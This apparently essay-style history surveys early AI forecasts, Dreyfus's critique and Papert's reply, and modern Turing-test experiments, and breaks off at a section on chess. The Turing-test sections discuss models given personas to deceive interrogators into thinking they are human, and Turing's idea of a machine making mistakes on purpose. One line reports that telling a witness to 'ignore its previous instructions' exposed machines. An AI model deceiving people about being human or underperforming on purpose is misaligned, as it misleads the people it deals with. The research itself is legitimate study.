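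How long a feature took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer. Evolution has no plan and selects only for survival and reproduction, so engineers might need ten years to build a feature that took a billion years to evolve, and a century to build one that evolved recently. Good was right to warn that abilities people share with animals could be harder to build than they look, but he had no estimate of how long it would take to build a machine with a lizard's abilities, and his argument needed one.

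His cost estimates have the same weakness. In 1959 he imagined spending $100 million on a machine "good enough" to design a better one, and his 1962 estimate was higher but very uncertain. A budget can lead to a date when people know what they are buying, as with a bridge, but nobody knew what to buy for an artificial brain. The passages that Muehlhauser collected contain no reasoning that links the price to the year.

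Good's forecasts were about when people would build the first machine that could do its own designers' work. His best-known idea, that machines would design better machines, might explain why progress would be very fast after that, but it does not help date the first machine either, because people would have to build it without such a machine's help.

### Newell and Simon's extrapolation

Newell and Simon argued from programs that already existed. In a 1958 paper with Shaw, quoted by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), they returned to their predictions about theorems and music and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach the necessary problem-solving power. They based this on their experience with heuristics in logic and chess.

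The extrapolation depended on several assumptions. According to a later essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of binary digits could stand for anything, including features of the real world. They also believed that people solve problems by using heuristics to search through possibilities. The Logic Theorist did this for logic, so on these assumptions a program for a harder subject would need more heuristics and a larger search, but no new principle.

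Newell and Simon tried to test their assumption that people solve problems the way their programs did. They asked a person to think aloud while solving a logic problem, then compared the transcript with the steps their General Problem Solver took on the same problem. In 1961 they called the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. That was a reasonable claim about people working on logic puzzles, but it was weak support for a forecast about mathematics and music.

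Herbert Gelernter's geometry program led him to a similar forecast with an earlier deadline. The program proved simple theorems from school geometry, such as the equality of the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle. In a 1960 article, Gelernter recalled that three years earlier most people had thought such a program would not exist by 1960. He added that almost no expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. Gelernter had taken the unexpected success with simple geometry as evidence that machines would soon solve much harder problems in number theory.

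### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, described the same error in his own field. In a report that Dreyfus quotes, he recalled that researchers made considerable progress in the first year and felt that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, and no machine produced high-quality translations without human help.

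Dreyfus gave the best-known illustration of this point. Two editors of an AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. Writers often credit Bar-Hillel with the name, but neither of these passages contains it. Muehlhauser found it in a 1982 article in *Fortune* magazine.

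An early success is sometimes a real first step. The Wright brothers' aeroplane stayed up for twelve seconds in 1903, and people who expected longer flights were right, because the brothers had tackled the main difficulty, control in the air, and later builders could improve on their solution. A person judging an early AI program therefore needed to know whether it had overcome the main difficulty of the larger problem or had worked only because the small problem lacked that difficulty.

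### The combinatorial explosion

For programs that searched, the main difficulty was usually the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. A program that has *b* choices at each step and looks *n* steps ahead faces *b*<sup>*n*</sup> sequences. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in draughts. At that average, a computer that checks a million sequences a second would need the following times to choose a single move.

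| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,807 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | About 280 million | About 5 minutes |
| 15 | About 4.7 trillion | About 55 days |
| 20 | About 80,000 trillion | About 2,500 years |

A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three or four moves further ahead in the same time, because each extra move multiplies the number of positions to check. Proofs and plans grow in the same way with each extra step. Someone who saw only the five-move program would miss this growth and think the problem nearly solved.

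Newell and Simon understood this and turned to heuristics. If a rule of thumb could discard four of the seven moves at every turn, the twenty-move search would fall to about 3.5 billion sequences and take just under an hour. The method works only if the rule rarely discards the best move. Dreyfus argued that nobody had found such rules for chess, since every known heuristic either discarded some good moves or left too many to search. The 1957 forecast in effect assumed that researchers would find such rules within ten years.

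### Shannon's doubts in 1961

At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly, because computers are universal in Turing's sense. He gave two reasons why this was of little practical use, in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces. One machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and the programmer must be able to describe the imitated machine in every detail. Nobody could describe the brain's circuits, or even how its individual parts worked.

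Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. An engineer can say what each transistor in an ordinary computer is for, but in the machine Shannon had in mind, only a whole group of components would have a describable function. It would naturally operate in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He warned that such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent.

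John McCarthy took the opposite side in the same discussion. He told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had also stressed the limits of computers, that Pierce's picture was static and relied partly on obsolete practices. McCarthy's warning against treating the limits of 1961 as permanent was fair, but it gave no reason to expect a solution by any particular date.

### Dreyfus's report

The fullest early criticism came from inside the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had worked. Brey (2001) writes that RAND recruited Dreyfus, through his brother Stuart, as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued his report in December 1965.

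He first reviewed the record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that quick results on simple tasks were followed by unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition was a partial exception because it had no easy early success. In 1959 Bar-Hillel had reported an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away. By 1963 another specialist expected machines to handle only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, in the foreseeable future.

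Dreyfus then argued that people avoid the combinatorial explosion because they don't search the way a computer does. In one of Simon's transcripts, a chess player says he notices an undefended rook and only then begins to work through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. He proposed that information from the whole board influences where the player looks, even though the player never explicitly considers it. He called this "fringe consciousness".

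Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor details. It could do so because they had already sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus replied that telling the essential from the inessential was the part of the task that required insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program ran. If another program had to make the distinction, he argued, it would need its own way of deciding what mattered, and so on without end.

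Dreyfus's argument about language relied on Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer work this out. He thought it absurd to give a machine an encyclopaedia of everything people know, since the number of such facts is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that even if a computer could store the facts, it could not search them all for every ambiguous word. He argued that people make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

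He used a horse race to extend this argument to everyday decisions. A program could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than an average tipster. But an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner might decide the race. The program could never finish examining every possibly relevant fact, so it would have to leave some out and would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

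Dreyfus also attacked the assumption that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps, some of them unconscious. Newell and Simon themselves counted five exceptions when they compared the General Problem Solver with the human subject. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Dreyfus accused them of using the assumption to explain away such differences and then citing the programs as evidence for it. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but he thought the equations were unknown and the computation would take far too long.

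From these arguments he drew a forecast of his own. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and denied that they formed a continuum.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, trial and error in mazes | Success |
| Non-formal activity | Understanding and translating natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Failure |
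| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Limited success |

He therefore recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for instance, a person could pick out the interesting part of the board and a machine could calculate the moves. He wrote that the limit "may be near", though he did not claim to know exactly where it was.

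### Papert's reply

Brey reports that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report. Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long reply in January 1968. He called Dreyfus's charges against Simon of misleading publicity unfounded and denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers, and an MIT program had since beaten him at chess. Papert also thought Dreyfus had mistaken specialisation for failure. He compared AI to aviation, where early researchers built whole aeroplanes but later ones could contribute by studying metals, which an outsider might not recognise as progress towards flight.

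Papert's strongest objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from "the puny machines of the first decade", without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. This omission turned out to be important. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone performed arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 of the 1950s.

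Papert found a related error in Dreyfus's reasoning. When one procedure was too slow, Dreyfus concluded that no procedure could do the job. He wrote as though a computer had to read a list from the beginning to find an item, although people avoid this in a telephone directory by using alphabetical order. Dreyfus had also written that a program could explore "all possibilities" in draughts up to twenty moves ahead. Papert showed that even with five choices at each turn, such a program would take centuries to play one game, so Dreyfus's contrast between easy draughts and intractable chess rested partly on an arithmetic mistake.

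Papert answered the horse race example by saying that people also overlook decisive facts. The example shows that a machine cannot be infallible, but not that it cannot do as well as an ordinary person. He also rejected appeals to how thinking feels. A player's impression of seeing the whole board at once does not show whether a machine could find the same move in another way.

Papert's defence also weakened the early forecasts. He thought a truly intelligent system would have to contain a great deal of knowledge, and that existing ideas might need a hundred person-years of programming or a memory of a billion binary digits. The limits of small programs written by one or two people therefore did not surprise him. On this view, neither the limits nor the successes of such programs reveal much about what machines will eventually do or how soon they will do it, yet Simon and Newell had used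 such programs to justify a deadline of ten years.

### The Lighthill report and Muehlhauser's verdict

Governments became more sceptical too. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was likely to do so soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In a 1973 report on AI, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason for the field's disappointing results. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

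The cuts show that officials had lost confidence, but they are weak evidence about the research itself. Another history in Muehlhauser's survey describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because useful applications kept attracting money, and Britain restored its funding in the 1980s. The boom came mostly from narrow systems built for particular jobs, so it did not support the early forecasts.

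Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century after its publication, expecting it to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that the field had hardly responded to it, and that those who did respond often misrepresented it. He had not yet explained his reasons in detail, and he acknowledged that he could not read the report without knowing what had happened since. Still, the later record supports his conclusion about the methods of the time. Hand-written rules and heuristic search did not lead to general ability, and the difficulties Dreyfus identified with context, relevance and pattern recognition were real.

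### Where Dreyfus's claims failed

Dreyfus was much less successful as a forecaster. Computers now beat the best human players at chess and go, and language models routinely work out that the toy box was in a playpen. In the university lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judges that neural networks outperform humans in three of the four fields Dreyfus examined, all except problem solving. The slides give no test results for this comparison. The exception for problem solving has weakened since May 2024, as language models have begun to solve research problems in mathematics.

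Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day. If so, neural networks do not refute him, because they learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. But Dreyfus's report also said that significant progress in the difficult areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", and neural networks run on digital computers. In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, Dreyfus again said that digital computers could not show intelligent behaviour. The defence also fails for chess, because Deep Blue, the computer that won in 1997, relied heavily on the kind of counting out that Dreyfus thought could not succeed on its own.

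His main mistake was to assume that a digital computer can use a fact only if it is stored as a separate item that the program can look up. He was right that nobody could list everything a reader knows about pens and boxes, but a language model contains no such list. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, much as Shannon had imagined for his new type of computer.

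## The Turing test as a measure of machine intelligence

Language models are the first programs to do well at Turing's imitation game in controlled experiments. Researchers can use the results to check his forecast and to see what the game measures, but both depend on the rules, and Turing described more than one version.

### How the game works

Turing started with a party game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, although insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. The players communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator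 can't tell them apart by voice.

A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Taken literally, this means the machine has to pass for a woman. Later in the paper, Turing gave the other part to a man. In most modern trials, the players' sex doesn't matter. A machine and a person both claim to be the person, and the interrogator has to choose between them.

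Turing pointed out that oral examiners already play a one-witness version of the game to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the witness answers that it would not scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner brings up Christmas, and the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the last answer, so a witness relying on prepared replies would soon run out of suitable ones.

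The interrogator may raise any subject that people can discuss in writing. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem with three pieces, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The main difference between the imitation game and chess as tests is the range of subjects. A chess program can win every game without being able to answer a question about poetry, but an interrogator can ask about both.

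Turing had begun with a narrower idea. In a 1948 report, he described a game in which a weak chess player has to guess whether the opponent is another weak player or written rules that someone carries out by hand. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) interprets it as a case where formal rules make human and machine behaviour comparable. Gonçalves writes in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) that Turing was content with chess as a first test until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. They thought chess unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, and they demanded mastery of human language. On this account, Turing chose conversation because his opponents had said machines would never master it.

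### A question, a forecast and a pass mark

Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. The game compares a machine's results with a man's. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine does as well as the man when it also fools them in 40 out of 100. The paper sets no fixed score or time limit for this comparison.

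The figures of 70 per cent and five minutes come from a forecast later in Turing's paper. He was predicting how well machines would do, and did not say that a machine with this score would have passed the test.

Many people have treated Turing's forecast as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of the judges. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) misstates the forecast further, saying that Turing expected machines to have a more than 70 per cent chance of passing. The 30 per cent rule is a poor test of whether people can tell a machine from a person, because judges who are wrong only 30 per cent of the time can usually tell the difference.

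Turing also answered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A person who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because of slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that the person could not think. A machine might likewise think in a way unlike ours and fail to imitate us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. He therefore treated success as sufficient evidence of thinking, but not as necessary for it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also reads him this way. A program that could design bridges and prove theorems, but always admitted to being a program, would fail the test, and we could infer nothing about its intelligence from that failure.

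### Chatbots before language models

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that answered typed sentences by rule. It looked for a keyword and rearranged the user's words around it. A rule for "I am" could turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it printed a noncommittal reply such as "Please go on". In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist, a role that suited it well because people expect a therapist to ask questions rather than supply facts.

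Some users took ELIZA for a person, and the tendency to see a mind in a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum described his experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum had replaced Turing's question, whether a machine could learn to do what people regarded as the hallmark of thinking, with the question of how little machinery it takes to mislead someone.

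Weizenbaum's approach dominated the contests that followed. The businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored a yearly prize for chatbots, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Joseph Weintraub, a psychology graduate who had become a programmer, won the first three contests with a program called PC Therapist. The organisers gave an award each year to the most humanlike entry, even when no program came close to fooling the judges. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) cites a 2012 survey which found that the entrants relied mainly on scripted replies and often could not keep up a coherent conversation. In 1995, Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize".

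In June 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test because it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. This was just over the popular 30 per cent threshold for five-minute conversations. With so few judges, the rate for a larger group could plausibly have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The character also made the test easier, because judges could attribute mistakes that would otherwise have exposed the program to the boy's age or to his writing in a foreign language.

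### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Better evidence came from two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first used a simpler game with one witness at a time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after five minutes, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA. The title overstates this result. In a game with one witness, 54 per cent would show that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from people only if real people scored about the same, but they were judged to be human more often.

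A game with two witnesses avoids this problem, because the interrogator compares a machine with a person and knows that exactly one of them is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first version March 2025), Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted in two windows at once for up to five minutes, and each message could have at most 300 characters. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

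The machine witness was GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, or a version of ELIZA. Some of the language models received brief instructions, which explained that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and included background such as recent news. In other games the model also received a persona, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

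| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups | Interrogators right, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, brief instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

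Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did not identify the human significantly more often than chance. Both models with a persona passed in both groups. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, since people who were guessing would have picked it as the human half the time.

The score of 73 per cent is odd, because a machine that behaved exactly like a person would score 50. Rahimov and colleagues regard anything above 50 as a sign that the experiment went wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave, and a machine can match that idea better than a real person does. They also point out that some people would beat others at the same game. This explanation is plausible, but it means the score measures how well a witness meets people's expectations, which is quite different from intelligence.

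The conversations support this view. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Turing's rules let an interrogator ask about anything, but most people do not use that freedom in an eight-message chat, so the test is much narrower in practice than the rules suggest.

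Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. 205 online participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama with the persona 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. ELIZA and Llama each scored about ten percentage points lower than they had with online participants in the shorter games, but interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model.

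### Stricter and longer trials

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues changed the rules and got a different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They set no time limit and, as Turing's original question requires, also ran the game between a man and a woman as a benchmark. Their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97 per cent of cases. The difference may come more from the model and its instructions than from the rules, because GPT-4 Turbo was older than the models that passed in San Diego, where the similar GPT-4o also did badly with brief instructions.

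Rahimov and colleagues object that Jones and Bergen's participants had little reason to try hard. Participants received no bonus for a correct verdict and did not have to show that they understood the task, and switching between the roles of interrogator and witness may have confused them. In their own trial, Rahimov and colleagues gave participants a short quiz, paid the interrogator and the human witness a bonus if the interrogator was right, and allowed five minutes with two witnesses. Interrogators identified a model with a humanlike persona in 22 of 31 games (71 per cent). In a two-minute version with one witness and no bonus, they identified it in 18 of 41 games (44 per cent).

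The comparison does not show how much the bonus helped, because the two versions also differed in length and in the number of witnesses. The sole witness in the short version was always a machine, so a participant who answered "machine" every time would have scored 100 per cent. The model also had only about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the larger Llama. The trial makes it plausible that motivated judges do better, but it does not show whether they would identify a leading model.

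The longest games took place in Finland in May 2026 and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They registered this prediction before the trial. They gave the model the instructions for human players and had it write its own prompt, instead of writing a persona for it, and added only a rule about the length of answers. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

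This met the researchers' standard for a pass, which was that judges should not do significantly better than chance. That standard is easier to meet with a small sample. Over 36 games, judges who could pick out the human 60 per cent of the time would usually not have scored significantly better than chance. The games also tested the machine less thoroughly than their length suggests, since the median judge asked only five questions. The results are more informative about how judges went wrong. When judges relied on wording, most often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, they were wrong much more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal experience or used their knowledge of language models' weaknesses.

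### Scoring Turing's forecast

| Reading | Requirement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast as Turing wrote it | Average interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; Jones and Bergen's results meet it about 25 years late |
| The replacement for "Can machines think?" | Interrogators wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman | No date | GPT-4 Turbo failed; the later trials did not include the original game |
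| The popular rule | 30% of judges fooled | Usually given as 2000 | Missed; claimed for Eugene Goostman in 2014 |
| Indistinguishable from a person | Interrogators no better than chance | No date | Met by several models against ordinary judges |
| Turing's 1952 remark | A real chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | Probably too pessimistic if ordinary judges count |

Turing's forecast took about 75 years to come true, instead of the 50 he had allowed. If one accepts the result for Eugene Goostman, whose judges were right about two-thirds of the time, the forecast was only 14 years late, but a program with scripted replies fulfilled it. Machines can probably now also pass Turing's stricter test, which requires them to fool interrogators as often as a man posing as a woman does. Nobody has measured how GPT-4.5 compares with such men, but they would have to fool interrogators in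 73 per cent of games to match it.

A program can come close to Turing's 70 per cent figure with almost none of the abilities he had in mind. Jones and Bergen's online participants chose correctly 73 per cent of the time against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. That is only three percentage points from what Turing expected by 2000. Present-day judges may be unusually easy for ELIZA to fool, since some chose it as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Even so, it would have been a mistake to treat the year in which a program reached Turing's figure as a landmark on the way to human-level intelligence.

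### Gullible judges

The ELIZA effect is the most common reason for distrusting the test. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* describes a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, where the computer scientist Alan Kay compared chatbots to puppets. An audience knows a marionette is made of wood, but its gestures still move them. On this view, Turing overestimated people, who see minds everywhere, and a test that relies on their judgement cannot distinguish a thinking machine from a puppet.

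Gonçalves replies that Turing knew about the effect. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in an object where another, who has worked out the rules it follows, sees none. Gonçalves thinks this is why Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators, since experts would be biased the other way and explain away whatever a machine did.

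The two-witness game partly answers the objection. An interrogator who sees a mind in everything must still choose between a machine and a real person, which is why people picked ELIZA as the human in only 23 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games. But forcing a choice corrects only for general credulity. It does not help an interrogator who is wrong about how people and machines differ, as the Finnish judges were when they trusted colloquial language.

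### Deception

Another complaint is that the test rewards lying. The machine has to claim to be human, and it gains nothing from doing arithmetic quickly or knowing more than a person would. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

Gonçalves denies that Turing encouraged trickery. In a 1951 lecture, Turing warned that choosing a machine's education so that it took on a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". In the 1950 paper, he expected a machine to acquire human fallibility naturally through learning. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody designed it specifically to pass. That conclusion goes too far, because Turing also wrote that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would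 deliberately introduce mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Gonçalves noticed this tension but left the reader to reconcile the two passages.

In the San Diego experiment, instructions to adopt a persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent, although the model's knowledge and ability to reason were unchanged. Such a large change counts against the test's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a machine cannot win by tricks alone because it has to seem more human than half of its human rivals. The first point is fair, since a model without instructions might admit to being an AI. The second is weaker, because if interrogators treat slang as a sign of a human, a machine can beat its rivals by using more slang than they do.

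Bergen concedes that the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish trial, in which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions, suggests that newer models have begun to improve at this. It shows that a model can plan how to pass as human, which is an intellectual achievement of a sort, but only one ability.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no such performance could be sufficient for intelligence. In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" he imagined a machine built for a test of fixed length, say an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in that time and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. During the test the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the one so far and types the next line from it. This machine would pass, but it only looks up text, and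 all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the list.

Nobody could build a machine that passes a long Turing test by looking up whole conversations in a table. Suppose an interrogator can choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. A conversation with four such messages would need a table with 1,000<sup>4</sup>, or a trillion, entries, which a large data centre could store. With 20 messages, the table would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. A machine that keeps up a long conversation must therefore use a more efficient method, and the ability to respond sensibly to new combinations of ideas is at least part of what we mean by intelligence.

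Despite this reply, Block's argument still holds as a point about definitions, because even an impossible machine can show that behaving intelligently is different from being intelligent. Turing's question allows this kind of example because it was about "imaginable computers". The argument is a much weaker objection to using the test as evidence of intelligence. It also gives a reason to prefer long tests, since a machine could cover a larger share of a short conversation with prepared material.

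Segersven and Henttonen make a related defence, arguing that critics who dismiss success as surface mimicry underestimate how much a speaker has to know to be accepted as a member of a community. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the game as a test of credible membership in a particular social group and do not claim that it measures intelligence in general.

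### French's subcognitive questions

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in his 1990 paper "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" that the test was too hard for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. People have many unconscious associations that come from living in a human body and a human culture. An interrogator could test for these by asking how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most people find it a poor name, though few could say exactly why. The interrogator could ask a sample of people many such questions beforehand and then see which witness's answers were closer to theirs. French thought no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as we have, so the test would detect only human intelligence.

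Turing had already accepted that an intelligent machine might fail, so this does not contradict his claim that success would be sufficient. But it makes the test less useful, because failure would be uninformative. French's prediction about what success requires has held up poorly. Language models have no bodies, but they learn from text written by people who do, and that text carries many of the same associations. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

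Some evidence supports French. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier trial among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. An interrogator with firsthand experience of an activity may still be able to ask the kind of question French had in mind. The average interrogator in Turing's forecast would lack that experience on most subjects and would not have polled anyone about cereal names.

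### The game as a thought experiment

Some of these objections are weaker if Turing never meant anyone to run the test. Gonçalves reads the 1950 paper as an argument about what digital computers could do in principle, with the imitation game used to illustrate it. He notes that only a little over three of its 28 pages introduce the game, while more than 18 discuss the objections Turing considered and machines that learn. Critics such as Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who called the test harmful in 1995, took the changing versions of the game for careless experimental design. Gonçalves thinks Turing varied it on purpose to answer particular opponents. Jefferson, for example, had suggested placing a mechanical turtle beside a real one. He expected this to expose the impostor because sexual behaviour depends on hormones. Turing's game between a man and a woman mirrored this idea.

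Gonçalves says that the early AI researchers McCarthy and Minsky never considered running the test and used it as a definition of their field's problem. Sarah Dillon, a professor of English who spoke at the anniversary meeting, warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time". The New World reports that nearly all the speakers judged the test meaningless, both now and when Turing proposed it.

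The text supports Gonçalves only in part. Turing said his question concerned imaginable computers, not the ones then available, but he called this "only the short answer" and promised to return to the matter. When he did, he wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves interprets the experiment as building a learning machine. Even so, Turing had attached a date, a duration and a percentage to it, and in doing so he invited later attempts to measure them.

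## The argument from chess to general intelligence

Chess, unlike the imitation game, tests only one skill. Anyone who treated a win at chess as a sign of human-level intelligence therefore needed a reason to expect a good chess machine to be good at other things too. Several early researchers gave one, and it was more plausible in the 1950s than it may seem now.

### Shannon's dilemma

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would be "a wedge in attacking other problems". He gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules exactly define the allowed moves and the goal. The game is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily. Positions change in definite steps, which suits a digital computer. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking.

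Shannon argued from this last point that once a machine played chess well, people would have to either admit that mechanized thinking was possible or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Someone who believed both that chess takes thought and that machines cannot think would have to give up one of these beliefs.

People later drew a broader conclusion from Shannon's dilemma than it supports. Someone can admit that a machine can do one kind of thinking without accepting that it can do the other kinds, and Shannon did not claim that a good chess program would be intelligent in general.

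He did not mention another possible reply, that people play chess by thinking and machines play it by other means. We can say that a shopkeeper adds up a bill by thinking while a mechanical cash register does it with gears. This does not change what we mean by "thinking", because we never assumed that thinking was the only way to reach a correct total. The reply is fair only if the person making it can explain what thinking is without just listing what machines cannot yet do.

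### "The core of human intellectual endeavor"

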